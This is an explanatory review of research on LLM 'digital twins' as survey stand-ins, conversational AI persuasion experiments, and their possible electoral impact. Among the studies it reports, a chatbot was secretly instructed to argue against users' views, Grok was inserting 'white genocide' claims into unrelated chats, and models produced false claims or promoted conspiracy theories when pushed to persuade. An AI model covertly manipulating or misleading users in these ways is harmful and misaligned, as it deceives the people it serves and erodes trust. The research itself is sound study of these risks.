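*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reported a much less favourable result. The researchers built digital twins of people who had each answered over 500 questions, including personality and reasoning tests. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation, and compared the 1,784 who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes.

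The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, which means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variance in people's answers (0.20² = 0.04). Even with the best possible rescaling of the twins' answers, the typical error would be only about 2% smaller than if the average were predicted for everyone.

Peng and colleagues also measured how close the answers were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with demographic facts alone and 0.734 with no personal information, while random answers scored 0.629. The researchers describe five distortions:

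- Twins differ too little from one another. Their answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They rely on stereotypes. A twin's answers were closer to those of a simulation built from demographics alone than to those of the real person.
- They represent some groups better than others, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
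- They lean towards certain views. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more willing to accept algorithms in hiring.
- They are too rational and know too much, for instance when a question has an objectively correct answer.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives an example of stereotyping, in which models treated a weak predictor of people's answers as a strong one. In the study, 31 models simulated 30 people's answers to a question about disliking change. The simulated answers hardly correlated with the real ones (0.05 on average), but they correlated strongly (−0.72) with how relevant each person had said the changes were to them. For the real answers, the correlation with relevance was only −0.14.

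*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that twins built with other models were also more rational than people. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine because they prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. Among twins built with five models, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects found in the human sample.

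### The 3% result

A person's simulated twin can seem accurate just by reflecting common opinions, such as a dislike of hidden fees. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (August 2026), Ahn, Mao and Lee removed this advantage by subtracting the average human answer to each question from both the real and the simulated answers, leaving only how individuals differed from the average. The simulations accounted for 3.05% of this variation, compared with 53.6% for people's own answers when asked again.

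The paper covers more than 400,000 participants in four datasets, but the 3% figure comes from 1,728 people in the data that Peng and colleagues had collected, so it is a stricter analysis of the same twins and not independent confirmation. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.7%, for a fine-tuned model on studies it had not seen in training, to 10.8% on four political questions, where party and ideology accounted for most of the success.

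The personal data carried some information. When Ahn and colleagues gave each twin another participant's profile, the share fell to 0.03% or less in all 10,000 random shuffles. But a profile mostly describes what a person is like in general, and most of what the simulations missed was how a particular person reacts to a particular question. A frugal man might love expensive watches, for example.

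### Why the two sets of results differ

One reason is the choice of measure. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, and they point out that Park and colleagues had calculated them across questions for each person. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a survey asks people to rate honesty, traffic jams and their local council out of 10, and the average ratings are 9, 2 and 5. A simulation that gives everyone those three ratings will correlate strongly with almost any individual's ratings, but it can't predict which of two people likes the council more.

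The measure doesn't explain everything, because the simulations in the 2026 version of Park's study did succeed at telling people apart. The best prompted simulation beat always guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. On questions with ordered answers, the estimated correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between people's original answers and their answers when retested.

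The questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the rest covered politics, religion, family and work, which people had discussed at length or answered related questions about. A personality test is much less useful for predicting whether someone would share a particular article. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites similar evidence from Kim and Lee, who fine-tuned a model on the General Social Survey. The model predicted missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey.

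Park's model was also newer, though Peng and colleagues got no better results from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro than from the older GPT-4.1. The 3% is therefore best read as a result for unfamiliar questions and twins built mainly from test scores, not as a limit on all language models. The result still matters commercially, because a company that already has answers to similar questions has less need for a simulation.

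### Why averages are easier

Averaging cancels out individual errors, but not errors that all the simulated people share. If the individual errors are independent, then:

(error in the average)² = b² + σ²/n

Here b is the shared error, σ is the typical size of the individual errors and n is the number of simulated people. Suppose σ is 25 points on a 100-point scale and b is 3. The typical error is about 25 points for one person but only 3.1 for the average of 1,000 people. Simulating 10,000 people would reduce it to 3.0, and adding more could not bring it below b. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the error level off in practice at around 50 to 100 simulated people.

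The shared error can be large. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They estimated that asking about ten real people would have been roughly as accurate.

Predicting individuals more accurately can make a group forecast worse. If 60% of people support a policy and a model has no way to distinguish them from the rest, the most accurate prediction for each person is "support". That prediction will be right for 60% of people, but the simulated poll will show 100% support. Assigning "support" at random to 60% of people would make the poll show the correct level of support, but would be right for only 52% of individuals. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports this kind of conflict, as do Wang and colleagues.

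A researcher can avoid the problem by asking the model to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer, instead of asking it to play individual respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 59 questions about economic opinions. Ordinary chatbots were generally better at estimating percentages. Base models, which have not had the training that makes them helpful assistants, were better at generating a realistic variety of individual answers. When chatbots played members of different groups, their answers differed between groups about twice as much as real people's answers do.

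### Predicting the results of experiments

An experiment measures the difference between two groups, so an error the model makes in both may partly cancel out. If a model overstates support for a tax by 5 points both with and without a persuasive message, it will still estimate the message's effect correctly.

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to an article from QUT, an Australian university, they took 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants and asked GPT-4 how people with various profiles would respond to each version of the material. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that the model did about as well as human forecasters.

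According to the article from QUT, the finding may apply only to text-based survey experiments in the United States. Models also tend to overestimate the size of effects. In Park's five experiments, the simulations built from interviews and surveys ranked the effects in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were a median of 4.9 times too large. With demographic prompts, the effects were 8.2 times too large, and the simulation of one experiment showed a significant effect where the experiment with people had found no clear one.

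This could ruin an experiment planned using the simulation. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so overstating the effect 4.9 times makes the sample about 24 times too small. A researcher who needed 2,400 people would recruit 100.

### Models trained on human behaviour

Training models to be helpful may be part of the problem. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a study of about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments, which found that this training makes models worse at imitating people and that the effect grows with each generation. Some researchers have therefore trained models specifically on human behaviour.

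Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, was trained on the individual choices people made in many psychology experiments. It can predict the choices of participants who were not in its training data. However, Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur and found that these twins performed worse than twins built on GPT. The researchers suggest that Centaur's older underlying model or the format of their questions may explain the difference.

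Schröder and colleagues tested whether Centaur and other models respond to the meaning of a question or only to its wording. They changed a few letters in moral scenarios, so that cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him", and compared the models' ratings with those of 374 people. They concluded that the models can't reliably simulate human psychology (Dataconomy, *Study finds LLMs cannot reliably simulate human psychology*, 2025).

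In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report on Chiron, a model from November 2026 trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. It predicted individual answers and choices with an average accuracy of 50%, compared with 39 to 42% for leading general models. It also predicted the direction of the difference correctly in 90.5% of comparisons from 15 experiments that the researchers had kept out of its training.

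Chiron exaggerated effects much less than the general models did. Its average error was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the general models. But an error of 0.22 is still about as large as many real effects, including the benefit politicians gained from calling a true story misinformation in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues. The direction score is based on only 42 comparisons, and since the experiments came from published studies, the training data of the language model Chiron was built on may have included descriptions of some of them.

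### Polls, policies and messages

Companies are already building these simulations while the disputes continue. Peng and colleagues report that Simile raised $100 million and that other firms in the field are valued at around $1 billion. Columbia Business School's *Digital Twins Lab* offers a tool in which 2,000 digital twins answer an uploaded survey. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a simulation that the company Semilattice built for a customer interested in small merchants who take card payments. The simulation's typical score was 0.775, compared with 0.734 on the same measure for Peng's model without personal information. The comparison is loose because the questions were different. Semilattice had also used AI to extract its test questions and answers from people's public writing instead of surveying them.

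The evidence on polling is discouraging. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated US public opinion poorly in Pew Research Center tests, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes how the twins also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

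Familiar questions make simulated respondents look more accurate than they are. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulated answers came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points. Morris, Leff and Enns work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has the opposite commercial interest to Simile.

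Polls are also used to detect changes in opinion. Zhang and Ma simulated respondents during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that telling the models the date and recent events did not consistently improve their predictions. A simulation that can't reliably use new information can't replace a poll taken after a scandal or a market crash.

Simulations may be more useful for filling in detail that a survey is too small to provide. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that correctly predicted which of two groups would score higher 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held out from training, about 4.5 in every 100 of its answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group would raise that to 5.6, so most of the accuracy came from knowing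 the country rather than the group.

A government that wants to test a policy usually needs to know what people will do, and results from the money games suggest that simulations predict actions less well than opinions. Stereotypes in simulations could also mislead officials. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a city whose simulation shows conservative residents all preferring paper forms, so planners tell them less about digital services.

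Simulations are better suited to testing messages, because a campaign or advertiser needs to know only which message works best. If simulations overestimate every message's effect fivefold, the ranking stays the same. But the 70 experiments covered very different materials, and it is harder to rank 50 versions of the same leaflet whose real effects differ by half a point. A sensible campaign would use simulations to discard the weakest drafts and test the rest on real people.

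Even after such a test, the campaign wouldn't know which voters to send the leaflet to. To work that out, it would need a twin to predict the leaflet's effect on one person, and that effect is usually much smaller than the errors twins now make on a single new question.

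## What makes conversational AI persuasive in experiments

The model writes each reply in response to the previous message, so campaigns can't test a conversation in advance as they can a leaflet. To learn whether AI conversations persuade people, researchers have to let real people have them.

### How researchers measure the effect

In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. If average agreement rises by 12 points after the persuasive conversation and by 1 point in the control group, the persuasion effect is 11 points.

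These effects are average shifts on a scale, so they don't measure how many people changed their minds. An effect of 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11 points, or that one person in five moved by 55 and the rest did not move.

The largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The back-and-forth itself made a difference, as a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.9.

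### Training and instructions matter more than size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each of several changes added to a model's persuasiveness.

| Change | Typical effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
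| The same method, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from text. OpenAI, their developer, had not published what it changed. The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model chose one. Training a chatbot to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, by contrast, made it no more persuasive. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%.

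Choosing among replies made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that "very small, widely-available models" can match huge proprietary ones. This makes it less likely that only the owners of the largest datacentres will have highly persuasive models, although companies with the best training methods would still have an advantage.

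The researchers compared eight sets of instructions for the model. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to a person's moral values and deep canvassing both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Deep canvassing starts by drawing out the other person's views, as in the doorstep conversations that Broockman and Kalla tested. Both methods may still work when humans use them, since people may not believe that a machine sympathises with them.

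### More claims, and more false ones

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, 466,769 in all. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

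Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the persuasive effect someone could achieve by combining the best model, training and instructions. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation in the study.

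The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A more likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, because training on successful conversations made models about five percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

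### AI against expert persuaders

If information is what persuades people, an AI that writes instantly should be more persuasive than even a very good human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

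Most of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to the coached debaters' speed and length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also judged accuracy poorly, as the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had made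 things up.

In a narrow sense, this is the "superhuman persuasion" that Altman predicted, but the AI's advantage comes more from writing quickly than from deep insight into people. The rules also favoured the AI by barring the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a campaign worker could do. The experiment covered only typed conversations between strangers, whereas fundraisers and debaters usually speak to people in person.

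Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Candidates, ballot measures and adverts

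People's views on candidates are harder to change than their views on policies. In the *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, models argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. The conversations moved more than 2,300 participants by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes.

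Effects were larger outside the 2024 US presidential election, by which time few Americans had much left to learn about Trump. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had effects of more than 10 points, which fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade more people on ballot measures than in general elections.

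Vargiu and Nai also note that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though all the models were told to stick to facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but a covert campaign would not tell its targets this.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with real campaign adverts. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, on immigration and the minimum wage. They measured the share of participants who supported a position, so one point means one more supporter per hundred people. On immigration, AI raised support by 20.3 points and a video advert by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI raised it by 13.6 points and an advert by 5.9, though the advert figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. The comparison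 is better evidence about format than about eloquence, because the adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot.

### Whether asking for facts always helps

Chen and colleagues gave half of the chatbots the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the 2025 *Science* study, and the other half a plain instruction to persuade. On average, the fact-based instructions made no difference. In the second experiment, in November 2025, the results varied widely between models.

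| Model | Plain instruction (points) | Fact-based instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error. The drop for GPT is more convincing because GPT-4.1 also dropped, from 17.1 to 12.7.

To find out why, the researchers had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link with how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 did this most often when given the plain instruction. But a chatbot may suggest an action because the person already seems to be becoming persuaded, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion instead of a cause.

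This conflicts less with the earlier work than it appears to, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a chatbot cited evidence, while Hackenburg's teams counted checkable claims, and a reply can contain many claims without naming a source. The contest with the debaters can't show which instructions are best, since all the AIs in its attitude experiments had fact-based ones. Lin's team found that models were less persuasive when forbidden to use facts, but Chen and colleagues argue that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation in general. The 2026 results do show that the same instructions can make one model more persuasive and another less so.

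### Correcting false beliefs and creating them

Conversational AI can use the same ability to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited believers days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Participants described their theory, and a model argued against it. Their belief fell by about 7 points more than that of people who chatted about something else. The conversations also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did.

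After the assassination attempt on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, so the model had few facts to offer. It relied more on asking questions and urging caution until more was known, which suggests that persuasion doesn't require many facts. But conversations about Kirk's death had no detectable effect on belief in conspiracies about another attack a few weeks later.

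A model can argue for a conspiracy theory as persuasively as against one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, and the difference in size could be due to chance. The ordinary version, which has safeguards, was also about equally effective at raising and lowering belief. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against.

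When told to use only accurate arguments, the model still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. It made almost as many relevant claims per conversation as before, about 12 on average, so persuasion can't depend only on the number of claims. True facts support both sides of a policy debate such as the one over the minimum wage, but a model that has to defend a false theory with true statements has much less to work with.

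An honest follow-up conversation also left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. People who use such a chatbot outside an experiment would not automatically get that follow-up.

### The dispute over personalisation

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. In the experiment, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Its odds of increasing participants' agreement were 81% higher than a human's.

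Those figures compare a personalised AI with an ordinary human, so they don't isolate the effect of personalisation. Without the personal information, GPT-4's odds were 22% better than a human's, which could be due to chance. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), with 150 debates in each condition. The same information didn't make human debaters more persuasive.

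Other studies also found a benefit from personalising messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues matched messages to people's political ideology. In one experiment, people whose liberalism was one standard deviation higher would give a politician about $2 more out of $100 after a liberal message than after a conservative one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one experiment but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

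By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger *Science* study, personalisation added 0.4 points, and none of the three methods tested, which included extra training on personal data, added more than one point. This is the best available estimate, and it suggests that personalisation makes messages only slightly more persuasive.

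A simple example helps to explain why. Suppose message A moves young people by 10 points and older people by 8, while message B does the reverse, and the audience is half young and half old. Sending A to everyone moves people by 9 points on average. Sending each person the more effective message raises the average to 10, but if the sender picks correctly only 60% of the time, it is 9.2. Personalisation adds much only when people respond very differently to the same message and the sender can predict how. Digital twins are still poor at predicting how a particular person will react.

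A conversation is also partly tailored already, because the model answers whatever objection the person raises. Giving the model a list of personal details therefore probably adds less. But none of these experiments tested the kind of long-term companion or assistant that worried Barnes.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Persuasion matters most to a campaign when it leads people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, published in April 2026, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Only people who entered their name and email address and completed every step counted as having signed. The researchers collected 17,950 responses across two experiments.

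Talking with a persuasive model raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment.

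Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act also worked well, as did leading them through a series of small commitments. How much people felt they had learned was closely linked to changes in attitude but not to signing.

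The researchers think the two effects come from different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. For example, a committed supporter of nuclear disarmament has little room to become more supportive, but may not yet have signed a petition.

These correlations come from too few conditions to show that attitudes and actions are unrelated. With 15 conditions, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and with eight it has to reach about 0.7. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any link harder to see. But there is enough evidence to doubt that a campaign could use a ranking of chatbots by attitude change to find the one that gets people to act. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites similar results from charity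 appeals, in which a chatbot's emotional style and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on donations.

AI can also outdo professionals at getting people to act. In the last of the 2026 contests with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and experienced fundraisers increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also easier than most of what campaigns ask people to do.

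### Whether persuasiveness will keep rising

The 2025 *Science* study projects that a model trained with 100 times more computing power than the leading models of the time would be only 3.2 points more persuasive. Among commercial models, which companies train in different ways, it found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. New post-training is more likely to bring improvement, but that trend is hard to extrapolate because companies keep the details secret.

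Newer models seem to persuade better. An earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others found Claude 3.5 about as persuasive as human campaign material, while the 2025 models did better than that material. Chen and colleagues' two experiments both included Grok 4, so other models can be compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 was one point behind Grok, and GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead. But the margins of error are wide, and in the second experiment the models argued against people's existing views, whichever side they were on, so this is only weak evidence of progress within a few months.

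If more claims make AI more persuasive, people's reading speed will eventually limit the effect. Hackenburg's team modelled persuasion as rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling adds about the same amount. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. Another gain of that size would take about 114 claims and nearly 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of reading. A more capable model might avoid this limit by choosing the three facts that matter most to a particular person, but this kind of personalisation has added little so far.

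A plateau in persuasiveness would mean that new models kept improving on other tests but persuaded people no better than their predecessors. To detect one, researchers would have to keep the issues, instructions and type of participant the same, and include the same old model in every round for comparison. They would also need large samples, because with small ones they could easily miss a real improvement and report a plateau that isn't there. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's earlier views, researchers would need about 2,450 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6-point improvement.

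Even a real plateau in such data could have different causes. If longer conversations still changed people's views more, the plateau would reflect the test's format rather than a limit on how far people can be persuaded. Safeguards could also hide progress. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so it would score badly on that test however persuasive it might be without safeguards.

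## Whether AI persuasion changes elections

A model that shifts a paid volunteer's views by 10 points can change an election only if enough voters choose to talk to it and the shift lasts until they vote.

### From a conversation to a result

A simple formula connects the experiments to an election:

shift in vote share = reach × effect × persistence

Reach is the share of voters who have the conversation, effect is the change in support among them, and persistence is the fraction of that change left on election day. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 2% of voters and raises support for its candidate among them by 10 percentage points, and half of that change lasts until election day. The candidate gains 0.02 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points. If the new supporters would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the lead changes by 0.2 points, because the opponent also loses 0.1 points.

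| Case | Reach | Effect (points) | Persistence | Gain in vote share (points) | Change in lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2% | 10 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Voters who are harder to move | 2% | 3 | 33% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Five times the reach | 10% | 10 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A slight bias in a chatbot that half of voters use | 50% | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Few elections are close enough for the first two cases to matter, but some important ones have been. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, or about 0.009 points. The shift in any row of the table would have been large enough to close that gap. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points, slightly more than the first case could overturn. The second case uses roughly the effect and persistence that Lin and colleagues found for conversations about Harris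 and Trump, with the generous assumption that a point on their 100-point scale equals a percentage point of the vote.

The formula leaves out the opponent's campaign. If the opponent's chatbot is equally persuasive and reaches 1.5% of voters, the first candidate's gain falls from 0.1 points to 0.025. The formula also treats reach and effect as independent, although people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably follow politics closely and have firmer views than most.

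### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best evidence on AI persuasion outside surveys comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, much like commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

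The researchers randomly assigned 1,422 participants to an assistant with a secret instruction. It had to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but only briefly and at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 participants used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, 632 of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

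Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. Hidden persuasion shifted the vote in the intended direction by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

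After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. When the assistant did raise it, its sentences on the subject totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

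Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for the people who never received the argument doubles the estimate to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The top third of participants, ranked by how many openings their earlier chats had offered, received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were not persuaded any more than they were.

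Timing also made the open conversation look better, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people had last encountered the hidden argument days or weeks before. In an earlier test on the same platform, 60% of the effect of a directed conversation about social media remained after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be more than six times that of the hidden campaign.

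Users whose assistant had the secret instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't detectably use it less during the study. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would be more likely to be caught. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which made the interference obvious.

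The study covers only one issue, basic income. Persuasion should have been easier than in a real campaign because few Americans have firm views on this issue and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Other features of the study could have made the effect smaller than what a determined company might achieve. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, not its training, and kept the argument subtle. Participants had used the platform for only a month and knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information.

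The experiment also tested a chatbot that looks for openings to bring up politics, not one that slants its answers when users ask about politics themselves. Users rarely ask such questions. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, in which 0.51% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

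These are shares of conversations, but reach depends on the share of people who have at least one conversation about the election. If these conversations were spread evenly among users, someone who has ten conversations a week, or 80 in eight weeks, would have about a one in three chance of having at least one about the election. They are probably concentrated among people who like politics, so the true reach is lower, but it could still be far above 0.51%.

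A tiny effect from a very popular chatbot could therefore matter more than a large effect from a campaign's own chatbot. If the 1-point result is right and half of a state's voters use the chatbot, the lead changes by a full point (last row of the table), enough to have reversed the result in Georgia in 2020. That figure could easily be wrong, since the experiment's result is consistent with zero effect and voters are harder to move on a presidential race. But Velez and colleagues say that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

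### What Cambridge Analytica could do

People have worried before that a new technology could sway elections. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had acquired data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never installed the app that collected the data, but a friend had. The company advertised that it could infer voters' personalities and tailor messages to them. After a former employee described this to the press in 2018, many people concluded that the company had helped to decide the election.

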